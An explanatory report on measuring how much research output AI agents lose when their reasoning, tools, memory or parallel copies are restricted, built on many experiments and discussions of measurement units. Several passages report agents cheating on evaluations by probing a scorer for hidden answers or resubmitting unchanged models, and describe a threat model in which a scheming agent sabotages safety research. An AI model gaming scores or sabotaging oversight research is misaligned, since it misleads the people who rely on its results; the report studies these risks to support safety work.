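# Measuring the research lost when an AI's compute and tools are restricted

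## What is restricted and what counts as the loss

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to check whether they do. People did this work themselves for most of the field's history, but AI agents now do part of it. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and lets it act over many steps. A developer may want to restrict such an agent, because a system that works on AI safety isn't necessarily safe itself. The developer can let it think less, take away tools, wipe its memory or run fewer copies. A restricted model keeps the same weights, the numbers set by training, and only the conditions of use change. Any of these limits may reduce the amount of research done. The restriction's productivity loss is the fraction by which that amount falls, and most of the evidence on its size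 comes from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes.

### How an AI agent does research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 train bad habits out of small language models, such as sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents work on each habit in parallel. Each agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes up the best one as a short paper before it has any results. It also writes the training code, which a separate monitoring model must approve. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and sends it to an evaluator for scoring. It posts the score and code to a shared forum and repeats the process for up to 48 hours.

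Coding is only part of this loop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates it from the rest by having the model under test design experiments and interpret the reports, while a second, fixed model writes and runs all the code. A limit can therefore hurt an agent's judgement, its execution or both.

The research output at stake can be large. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. They scored methods from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on the correct answers). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production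 training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Why a developer would hold one back

Some of Wen and colleagues' agents cheated by flipping one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden test answers. The researchers had not foreseen this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. Most of it was minor, with the agent resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

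A worse case is scheming, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a plan in which each generation of agents helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. A scheming agent early in that chain could sabotage the research meant to catch its successors. The paper's main concern applies even to honest agents, which can make mistakes that human reviewers fail to notice. Copies with the same weights will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred copies may provide little more evidence than one copy's answer.

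Limiting an AI agent's compute and tools is a natural safety measure. An agent that can reason only briefly is less able to plan around its overseers, and one without internet access has fewer ways to act outside its task. Without lasting memory, an agent will struggle to carry a plan from one session to the next. Running fewer copies reduces coordination among them and leaves people less output to check. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

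These arguments are mostly about what limits should do, and a limit can fail to do it. Wen and colleagues considered capping how often their agents could submit answers for scoring. Only a very harsh cap, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed the cheating. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. A practical cap would therefore reduce the research done and add very little safety.

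A broader motive for restriction is what Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls "capability restraint": deliberately slowing or steering AI development so that safety work can keep up. Safety work takes time, even when AIs do most of it. Carlsmith roughly estimates when delay is worthwhile, assuming that restraint works perfectly and has no side effects. People face a background risk of death of about 0.75% a year, and civilisation faces perhaps a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

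In practice, rival states may refuse to join a pause, or join and cheat. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Enforcement strong enough to prevent this could concentrate power dangerously, and a badly designed pause could put authoritarian governments ahead. A pause would also delay any benefits of the technology. Carlsmith still favours serious effort towards restraint, but rejects the view that people should give up technical safety work for it.

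Restricting one research agent is a much smaller step, and a single developer can take it without a treaty. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot", the period in which AIs are capable enough to speed up safety work a great deal but not yet capable enough to overpower the people using them. Limits on how a strong model is used might keep it in that range for longer, but they help only if the model remains useful.

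### Four kinds of limit

Reasoning and token budgets cap how much a model thinks. A token budget limits how many tokens, or word fragments, the model may read and write on one task. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before acting. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum effort on the same research tasks.

Tool restrictions remove affordances, meaning anything the model may use or do, such as running code, browsing the web or seeing a score. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues removed web search and paper retrieval from their agents.

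Memory limits restrict what an agent can keep from one session to the next. Chen and colleagues' agents start every iteration in a fresh session, with a file listing what they have already tried and how each attempt scored. If a developer deleted that file between sessions, each agent would repeat its own failures unless it could find a record of them elsewhere.

The last limit is on parallel copies. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents at once, and a cautious developer could run one.

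The kinds of restriction overlap. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, all five agents kept working, but they lost a tool and a shared memory, and they could no longer work as a team because none could see the others' results. Token budgets and the number of copies also affect each other. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if each copy needs 100 times more computation to run, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many copies. Conversely, a developer who cuts each copy's thinking frees chips for more copies, so the loss depends partly on whether the rules allow the developer to run them.

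Restricting a model's compute and tools is different from training a weaker model, though the results can look alike. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more computation at the time of use can improve performance as much as three to ten times more in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A strong model with little compute might therefore score like a model that had much less training. But the strong model's full ability is still in its weights. Its developer can restrict it on one task and not the next, or quickly lift every limit. A thief who copies the weights and has enough chips to run them can do the same. A weaker model has no extra ability to unlock, so it is less useful if the developer later wants more from it, but also less dangerous if a safeguard fails.

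### The productivity cost

The definition is a simple ratio:

$$\text{productivity cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{restricted output}}{\text{unrestricted output}}$$

The loss is 0 if the restriction leaves research output unchanged and 1 if no output remains. Chen and colleagues' forum experiment gives a small example. They take the gap between the untrained model's safety score and a perfect score, and measure output as the share of it that the agents' best method closes. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the full set-up and 17.1% without the forum, so the loss from removing the forum is 1 − 17.1/23.3, or about 27%.

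The measured loss can also be negative. Agents without internet access, but with a literature review prepared in advance, closed 29.4% of the gap, which gives a loss of −26%. This is more likely to be noise than a sign that cutting off the internet improved the research, because each figure comes from a single run and Chen and colleagues saw larger differences than these when they repeated the same condition. The 27% is equally uncertain for the same reason. Measuring output differently, for example by counting usable methods, could also change the percentage for the same runs.

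The productivity cost is also called the tax, after "alignment tax". Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces that phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) uses the phrase more broadly, for whatever one gives up by insisting on an aligned system. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into lost performance, the expense of doing the alignment work, and the delay before release. The productivity cost is closest to lost performance, but it comes from the conditions under which the model is used, not from a change to the model.

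### Compared with what?

The formula compares a restricted model with the same model unrestricted. Developers also commonly compare the restricted model with a weaker unrestricted model, or with people working without AI, and the three comparisons are easy to confuse.

One experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn comes close to supplying all three. They gave Opus 5.0 four research tasks without showing it how its submissions scored, so it had to build its own measure of progress. They report results as a compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the best human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the researcher being tested needs to reach it. With the score withheld, Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.54. The table compares that figure with three alternatives on the same tasks, all with the score available.

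| Alternative | Its multiplier | Restricted Opus 5.0 relative to it | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0, unrestricted | 1.12 | about half | How much does the restriction cost? |
| Opus 4.5, an older model, unrestricted | 0.14 | nearly four times | Would a weaker model without the restriction do better? |
| Best human expert | 1.0 | about half | Would people do better without the AI? |

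Only the top row gives a productivity loss, about 51%. That loss is not necessarily a reason to abandon the restriction. A developer whose alternative is the older model, perhaps because they trust it enough to run it unrestricted, would lose far more by switching to it. Neither row shows whether the AI is worth having at all, which would require a comparison with people working without it.

The experts in the human row had an AI to write their code, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. They could also see their scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who, like the model, could not. A model that falls short of an expert can still be useful because it costs much less to run. Chen and colleagues put the running cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150.

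All of these figures are imprecise because they come from only four tasks. The 95% interval for what Opus 5.0 retained runs from 19% to 104% of its normal multiplier, so the restrictions could have caused anything from an 81% productivity loss to a slight gain. Its advantage over the older model is large enough that it probably holds despite this uncertainty.

### Why the size matters

A restriction that reduces research output too much can fail in two ways. The restricted model may produce so little that the developer would do better with one of the alternatives, which makes the restriction pointless. Or the model may still be worth using, but people under deadline lift the limit anyway. Leike objects to alignment taxes because they hinder adoption, above all in competitive markets. Limits on use are especially vulnerable to this problem because developers can remove them by changing settings,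 without retraining the model.

Finding that a restriction causes little loss is just as important. If repeated runs confirmed that agents with a good literature review lose nothing without the internet, a developer could no longer defend open internet access by saying that the research needs it.

The loss of research also affects how much a slowdown helps. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists too little time and too little investment in computing, money and staff among the extremely serious ways automated alignment research could fail. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith also asks that any slowdown leave enough computing for that research. If a restriction halved productivity, two years gained from a slowdown would produce one year's worth of work, assuming that output simply adds up over time.

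## Designing the comparison and choosing a unit

The productivity loss is a ratio of two outputs, so an experimenter needs two comparable sets of runs and a way to count what they produced. The choice of runs or counting method can change the result more than the restriction does.

### A sound restriction experiment

In the simplest design, one model attempts the same tasks with and without a limit, and nothing else changes. This takes care, because an agent's instructions usually mention its tools. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that translates mathematical statements from English into Lean, a language that a computer can check. They kept the task description and general guidance identical in every run and deleted only the entries for the missing tools. If they had rewritten the instructions each time,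 they could have mistaken the effect of better wording for the effect of a tool.

The restricted and unrestricted agents must be given the same tasks and compared task by task, because some tasks are much harder than others. If the unrestricted agent happened to get the easy ones, the restriction would appear to reduce research output more than it does.

The experimenter should also check that the limit changed how the agent worked. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Such a task can't show what the tool contributes, so Jarmak drops it from the estimate, under a rule set before anyone sees the results. A developer deciding whether to impose a restriction also needs a second figure that includes tasks that never needed the tool. These tasks are part of the agent's real work, and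 the restriction causes no loss on them, so leaving them out overstates the average loss. The experimenter should also check whether the restricted agent reached the same information by another route.

One run per condition is too few. *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared research agents with and without a stock of skills saved earlier in the run. It started both versions from the same saved state and ran each comparison twice. In 5 of 12 cases, the two repeats differed on which version did better.

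Repeating runs reduces only the error from chance variation within a task. The choice of tasks is often a bigger source of error, and the confidence interval should include it. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn run each model six times on each of eight tasks and then use a two-level bootstrap. They draw tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then draw runs within each of those tasks and recalculate the result. They do this 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. Results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so extra runs on the same tasks would narrow the interval only a little.

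An experiment can also be large enough to show that a limit lowers performance but too small to rank several limits. In *YouRA* (2026), researchers removed four components of a research agent, one at a time, on 30 matched combinations of model and task. Each removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but the data could not show which removal lowered it most, which a developer choosing between restrictions would want to know.

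Finally, the experimenter has to count everything each version uses. Jarmak includes failed calls, retries, abandoned attempts and the tokens used by any helper models. Including failures and retries matters here because a restricted agent may have more of them. Outsiders can seldom redo this count. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of the 24 working research systems they examined release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

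### Tuning both versions

A scaffold built for an unrestricted agent may work poorly for a restricted one. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hard web-research questions and capped how often it could use its search and browsing tools. They also tested a small addition to the scaffold that tells the agent after every step how many tool uses it has left. With 100 uses of each tool, the agent answered 12.6% of questions correctly without the addition and 14.6% with it. With 10 uses of each, it answered 10.3% correctly without the addition and 12.8% with it.

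Those four numbers give four different losses for one restriction:

| | Unrestricted agent, plain (12.6%) | Unrestricted agent, tuned (14.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted agent, plain (10.3%) | 18% | 29% |
| Restricted agent, tuned (12.8%) | −2% | 12% |

Compared with tuning both agents, tuning only the unrestricted agent more than doubles the apparent loss, while tuning only the restricted one makes it disappear. Accuracy varies by about 1.2 points at the larger allowance, so these loss estimates are imprecise, but the direction of each bias doesn't depend on the noise.

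A capable model may not adapt to a tight budget without help. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could predict their remaining needs, and found only a weak link between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget (a correlation of about 0.35). A developer who restricts an agent for months will presumably retune it, so the tuned figure is the relevant one in that case. The plain figure is a better guide to the first days after a sudden restriction.

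The unrestricted agent needs the same attention. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, can change scores greatly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix: 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If a restricted version scored 30%, the loss would be 9% relative to the lightly elicited model and 52% relative to the heavily elicited one.

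The gap may be smaller for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on coding tasks depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Even so, testing a model with only the best available scaffold may miss much of what it can do. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 147 software problems under the best of five scaffolds, but 184 under at least one of them.

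Giving an agent more tools doesn't always elicit better performance. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested every combination of five scaffold parts, including planning, memory and tool use. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.233 on a question-answering test with one tool alone and 0.177 with all five parts. Using the five-part agent as the unrestricted baseline would give a loss of −32%. The difference disappeared with the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for discovering new materials, an agent also did better without a tool that scored its candidates.

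If both agents are as good as their developers can make them, the unrestricted agent should do at least as well as the restricted one, because its developer can switch off any tool that gets in its way. If the measured loss is negative by more than chance would explain, someone has probably set up the unrestricted baseline badly.

Tuning also introduces bias, because people who keep adjusting a scaffold against the same tasks end up fitting it to them. Jarmak recommends setting some tasks aside before any tuning starts and reporting how many configurations the experimenter tried for each version. An agent adjusted over hundreds of trials has an advantage over one that was never adjusted.

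### When limits interact

Developers will often impose several limits together, and the combined loss may not equal the sum of the losses measured by testing each limit alone. In the Lean experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested an agent with all eight combinations of three tools on 400 theorems. One tool compiles the agent's code and returns the error messages, one looks up definitions, and one gets a first draft from a specialised model. With all three, the agent translated 60.5% of the statements faithfully.

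| Tools removed | Faithful translations | Points lost | Productivity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | | |
| Search | 58.75% | 1.75 | 3% |
| Compiler feedback | 36.0% | 24.5 | 40% |
| Both | 24.5% | 36.0 | 60% |

The losses from removing each tool alone sum to 26.25 points, but removing both produced a loss of 36 points. The two tools partly replace each other because both draw on the same Lean library. An agent without search can still learn from the compiler's error messages that a name doesn't exist. An experimenter who tested each limit alone would therefore have concluded that search was nearly worthless. Search added 12.4 points when the agent had no compiler and 1.2 points when it had one, averaged over runs with and without the drafting tool. The interaction is the difference between those effects, about 11 points.

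A full factorial design runs every combination of limits, so it reveals all such interactions, but each extra limit doubles the number of combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components with 8 of the 16 combinations. The researchers chose the eight so that interactions between pairs of components would not distort the estimate for any single component. However, those eight combinations can't separate one pair's interaction from another's. A developer worried about two particular limits can run just the four combinations of those two.

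Interactions are sometimes small enough to ignore. Ming Liu found that the sum of the five scaffold parts' separate effects explained 92% of the variation across all 32 combinations, and that this sum predicted new combinations better than a model with pairwise interactions did. Tool use accounted for most of the total effect, which makes a simple sum easier to fit. When two tools do overlapping jobs, as in the Lean agent, the sum predicts their combined effect poorly.

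### How TasteVal measures research

Research output is harder to count than correct translations. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, one of the more careful attempts, has eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning a model or making one resist adversarial prompts. One example task, which they wrote but did not use, is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on the selection predicts new text.

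Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher. A fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes code for it and is called the Coder. Monitoring models check that the Researcher leaves the coding decisions to the Coder and that the Coder offers no research advice. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, but its final result comes from a hidden set. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher's own thinking counts only towards the 120.

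For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline, which makes it a demanding standard.

A restriction that stopped an agent from cheating would lower its raw score, and the drop would look like lost research. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model audit every submission, then checked the suspicious ones by hand and discarded those that broke the rules.

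Jaffe and Sherburn summarise the results in two ways. The first is the **compute multiplier**, the ratio of the expert's GPU-hours (hours of chip time) to the model's at the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so they are compared at the lower of the two final scores. The stronger run counts only the hours it took to first reach that score, and the weaker run counts its whole 40-hour budget. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so that multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

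This measure has a limited range. It gives the same multiplier to every model that never matches the expert's first submission, and it doesn't reflect how far a model surpasses the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date (GPT-4, Opus 5.0 or the experts) and convert the result to expert units. In a restriction experiment, the unrestricted model is the natural reference, but a severe restriction could still put the restricted model below the measure's range.

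The **performance multiplier** ignores computing time and rescales the final score $y$:

$$\text{performance multiplier for one run} = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here $y_{\text{naive}}$ is the score of a deliberately weak solution and $y_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert baseline. Matching the naive solution gives 0 and matching the expert gives 1. Jaffe and Sherburn average the runs on each task, counting any below the naive solution as 0, and take the geometric mean over tasks. If no run on a task beat the naive solution, they count the task as 0.01, because a single zero would make the mean zero.

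The two measures can differ widely on the same runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a compute multiplier of 0.59 and a performance multiplier of 0.92, so it falls 41% short of the experts on the first measure and 8% short on the second. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their performance multiplier has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

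### The same runs in different units

The measured loss depends on the unit, as an invented example shows. An unrestricted agent reaches a score of 1.0, the expert's final score, after 20 GPU-hours and ends at 1.2 after 40. A restricted version reaches 1.0 only after 40 GPU-hours and ends there. The compute multipliers are 2 and 1, so the loss is 50%. The performance multipliers are 1.2 and 1.0, so the loss is 17%. Both figures are correct. They differ because the unrestricted agent's second 20 GPU-hours added only 0.2 to its score. When progress slows like this, a large difference in speed produces a small difference in the final score.

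The final-score figure also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the experimenter had used a better naive solution that scores 0.8 on the present scale. The agents' gains over it would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the loss would rise from 17% to 50% with no change in the research. The compute figure would stay the same, because it depends only on when each run reached a given result. That is a good reason to prefer the compute figure, although it doesn't measure how much better the unrestricted agent's final result was.

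To measure the loss in time or money, suppose the restriction caps the agent's thinking. To reach 1.0, the unrestricted agent spends $250 on model fees and 20 hours thinking while the chip is idle. The restricted agent spends $50 and 4 hours. Chip time costs $2.50 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn use. Output in these units means results per hour or per dollar, so the loss is 1 minus the time or money the unrestricted agent uses divided by the amount the restricted agent uses.

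| Unit | Unrestricted | Restricted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours to reach 1.0 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Final score after 40 GPU-hours | 1.2 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Success in 40 GPU-hours, pass mark 1.0 | yes | yes | 0% |
| Success in 40 GPU-hours, pass mark 1.1 | yes | no | 100% |
| Clock time to reach 1.0 | 40 hours | 44 hours | 9% |
| Dollars to reach 1.0 | $300 | $150 | −100% |

Success rate at a fixed budget is the most common unit in published benchmarks, and it suits tasks with a right answer, such as a proof. On open-ended work, the rate depends heavily on where the pass mark is set. Averaging over many tasks softens the jump from 0% to 100%, but the average still depends on the pass mark.

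The clock time needed to reach the same result matters most to a developer with a deadline. It includes thinking and waiting, which a count of GPU-hours leaves out. It can also favor running experiments in parallel, whereas TasteVal allows only one at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that parallel and serial computing are not interchangeable, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to learn from one result before trying the next experiment.

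The task time horizon isn't in the table because it can't be measured from a single task. The evaluation group METR defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Jaffe and Sherburn rejected it for TasteVal because it needs a pass mark for every task and human timings across the whole range of difficulty. It also converts poorly into lost output. If a restriction cuts the horizon from eight hours to four, the loss depends on how much of the research consists of tasks that take people between four and eight hours.

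Dollars per result can make a restriction look beneficial, as in the table, where the restricted agent produces twice as many results for the same money. In an actual case from the web-research experiment, cutting the allowance from 100 uses to 10 without the budget reminder reduced accuracy by 18% and the cost per question from 9.9 to 5.2 cents. The restricted agent therefore gave 56% more correct answers per dollar. That helps only if the developer can spend the savings on more questions and doesn't need the answers the agent now gets wrong. Jarmak prefers to plot accuracy against cost and discard any configuration that another beats on both, which avoids ranking a cheap but inadequate agent first because of its ratio.

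Money is also an unstable measure. Jaffe and Sherburn put an average run at $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. In early tests, a minor change to how the scaffold reused earlier text cut the Researcher's model fees to about a fifth without affecting its performance. An experimenter who made that change to only one version would find a large cost difference unrelated to the restriction.

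The best unit measures whatever the developer is short of. For a team with a fixed number of chips and a list of results it needs, that unit is the GPU-hours needed to reach the same result. Reporting the final score as well requires no extra runs.

### Budgets with several resources

Agents use many resources at once, and limiting one can make them use more of another. Removing search from the full Lean agent lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points, but the agent called the compiler 36% more often. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would have missed most of the restriction's effect.

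*EverMine* shows how to track resource use in a comparison. Li and colleagues had agents search for formulas that predict short-term cryptocurrency returns, and measured output by how well a portfolio of up to 30 formulas performed. One version of the agent could save skills, tools and rules for later use. The other kept its full history but could not add to its stored skills. Each run stopped when it reached any of seven limits: $10 of model fees, 1,000 submitted formulas, 16 processor core-hours, 10 million output tokens, 10,000 model responses, 100 gibibytes of data written, or 48 hours of active time.

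Removing saved skills had little measurable effect. Across six runs of each version with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average portfolio score was 0.0609 without saved skills and 0.0616 with them, a loss of about 1%. On later market data that the agents had never seen, the version without saved skills did slightly better. Every interval included zero. Li and colleagues also replaced the accumulated skills with the original set partway through runs, leaving the history and portfolio unchanged, to test the skills separately from the effort of building them. Again they found no consistent difference.

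To compare runs partway through, Li and colleagues define progress through the joint budget as

$$B(t) = \max_j \frac{C_j(t)}{L_j}$$

where $C_j(t)$ is the amount of resource $j$ used by time $t$ and $L_j$ is its limit. The formula covers six of the resources and leaves out active time, because queues for the model and the evaluator affect it. Suppose one run has used half its tokens and a tenth of its submissions, while another has used a tenth of its tokens and half its submissions. Both are at 50%, although they have spent very different things. As Li and colleagues put it, $B$ "does not assign exchange rates between resources". They therefore also report results against each resource separately.

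Using prices as the exchange rate between resources makes the comparison depend on who is paying. In Li and colleagues' pricing of Qwen, one day's workload came to 266 yuan at the official rates, but the hardware time cost 154 yuan. The ratio of token price to processor-hour price would also differ at another laboratory. A restriction that trades tokens for processor time could therefore save one developer money and cost another developer money, even if their runs were identical.

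## Limits on reasoning and tokens

Limiting how much a model can think is one of the easiest restrictions to impose, and how much it reduces performance depends heavily on the task. In published tests, a small thinking budget reduced the number of problems models solved by more than a quarter on one benchmark and by almost nothing on another.

### How tokens become research

A language model reasons by writing text, so limiting its tokens limits how much it can reason. A research agent with a larger token limit does much of its extra reasoning between experiments. It can study the last result more closely, predict the next one, read more papers, or work out why an attempt failed and try again.

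An agent that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can use the chip time for an experiment whose result is less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal by giving each model a description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same run, then asking it for the next score. They measured the error relative to how much scores in that run usually changed. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. Models have now closed about half the gap between those figures. The test did not vary how long the models thought, so it doesn't measure how many tokens a good prediction takes.

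Anthropic's Opus 5.0 proposed about 19 experiments per run at low effort, 25 at medium and 22 at maximum, so more thinking did not always lead to more experiments. It also cancelled more experiments at maximum effort than at low effort, an average of 1.25 per run compared with 0.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn also built a scaffold that forces the model to keep thinking while an experiment runs. The model may not sit idle until it has written 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished. With this scaffold, Opus 5.0 cancelled 3.4 experiments per run. Stopping a failing experiment halfway saves chip time, which raises the compute multiplier. The model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. It also searched the literature much more widely.

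### Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the three effort settings on all eight TasteVal tasks, changing only the effort of the model that designs the experiments. The losses below are relative to maximum effort.

| Effort | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Loss | Performance multiplier (95% interval) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 55% | 0.92 (0.72–1.16) | 17% |
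| Medium | 0.97 (0.58–1.81) | 25% | 1.07 (0.87–1.36) | 4% |
| Maximum | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | |

At low effort, the model needed more than twice as much GPU time to reach a given result, but its final result after 40 GPU-hours was only 17% worse. A team with idle GPUs might hardly notice the restriction, while a team that queues for every GPU-hour would lose about half its output.

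The intervals overlap, so these losses are rough estimates. The settings could still differ, because an unlucky choice of tasks tends to shift every setting in the same direction. An interval for the ratio between two settings would be a better test. Both measures put the settings in the same order, so less thinking probably does some harm, but the true loss at low effort could be well above or below 55%.

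A restricted new model can match an unrestricted older one. At low effort, Opus 5.0 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort (0.59) and slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.50). At medium effort, it scored above Opus 4.8 at maximum effort (0.84). With the best models' multiplier doubling every three months, low effort sets a developer back roughly three and a half months, and medium effort a little over one month.

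These runs show no sign that less thinking made the model more honest. Jaffe and Sherburn found cheating in one of 48 runs at low effort, two of 48 at medium and none of 48 at maximum. Those counts are far too small to rank the settings.

Maximum effort is not an upper limit on reasoning either. The forced-thinking scaffold was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary maximum effort, and its total cost was 53% higher. That comparison covers only six tasks, and its interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn's full results also list a multiplier of 2.11 for forced thinking, but judging by the run averages, it seems to cover a different set of tasks from the 1.29 in the table, so the two shouldn't be compared.

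If the 1.38 figure is right, a developer who treats maximum effort as unrestricted is already giving up about 28% of what the model could do. More thinking may be a poor way to recover it. The forced-thinking version of Opus 5.0 cost 42% more than the newer Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and their results were statistically indistinguishable.

### The price of a token cap

A token budget is a blunter limit than an effort setting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the gains from larger budgets in six models: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

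The models worked on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical advice), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it learned whether its answers were correct.

The researchers gave each attempt between 5 million and 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself. The researchers also reused data from two hacking tests with a similar set-up.

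They then plotted the average score against the number of tokens used. For attempt $i$, let $s_i$ be its best score and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The scaling curve is

$$S_i(t)=\begin{cases}s_i & \text{if } t\ge\kappa_i\\ 0 & \text{if } t<\kappa_i\end{cases}\qquad\qquad S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i(t)$$

An attempt that solves its task after 3 million tokens counts as 0 before that point and 1 from then on. Averaging over all $N$ attempts gives the share that had succeeded by $t$ tokens. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget.

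McFadyen and colleagues report the gain from a typical published budget to their own larger one. Read in reverse, it is the price of capping the model at the typical budget:

$$\text{productivity cost of a cap } t = 1-\frac{S(t)}{S(T)}$$

where $T$ is the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Cap | Larger budget | Points lost | Productivity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 28% |
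| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 19% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | under 1% |

The small losses on the two programming benchmarks are weak evidence about the effect of a strict limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, cutting a very large budget roughly in half did almost no harm, but a cap of 1 million tokens could lower the score far more. HealthBench is better evidence that some work needs few tokens, because a cut from 10 million tokens to 16,000 lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

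The figures in the top two rows are less precise than they look. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set has only twelve problems, so one problem can noticeably change the average.

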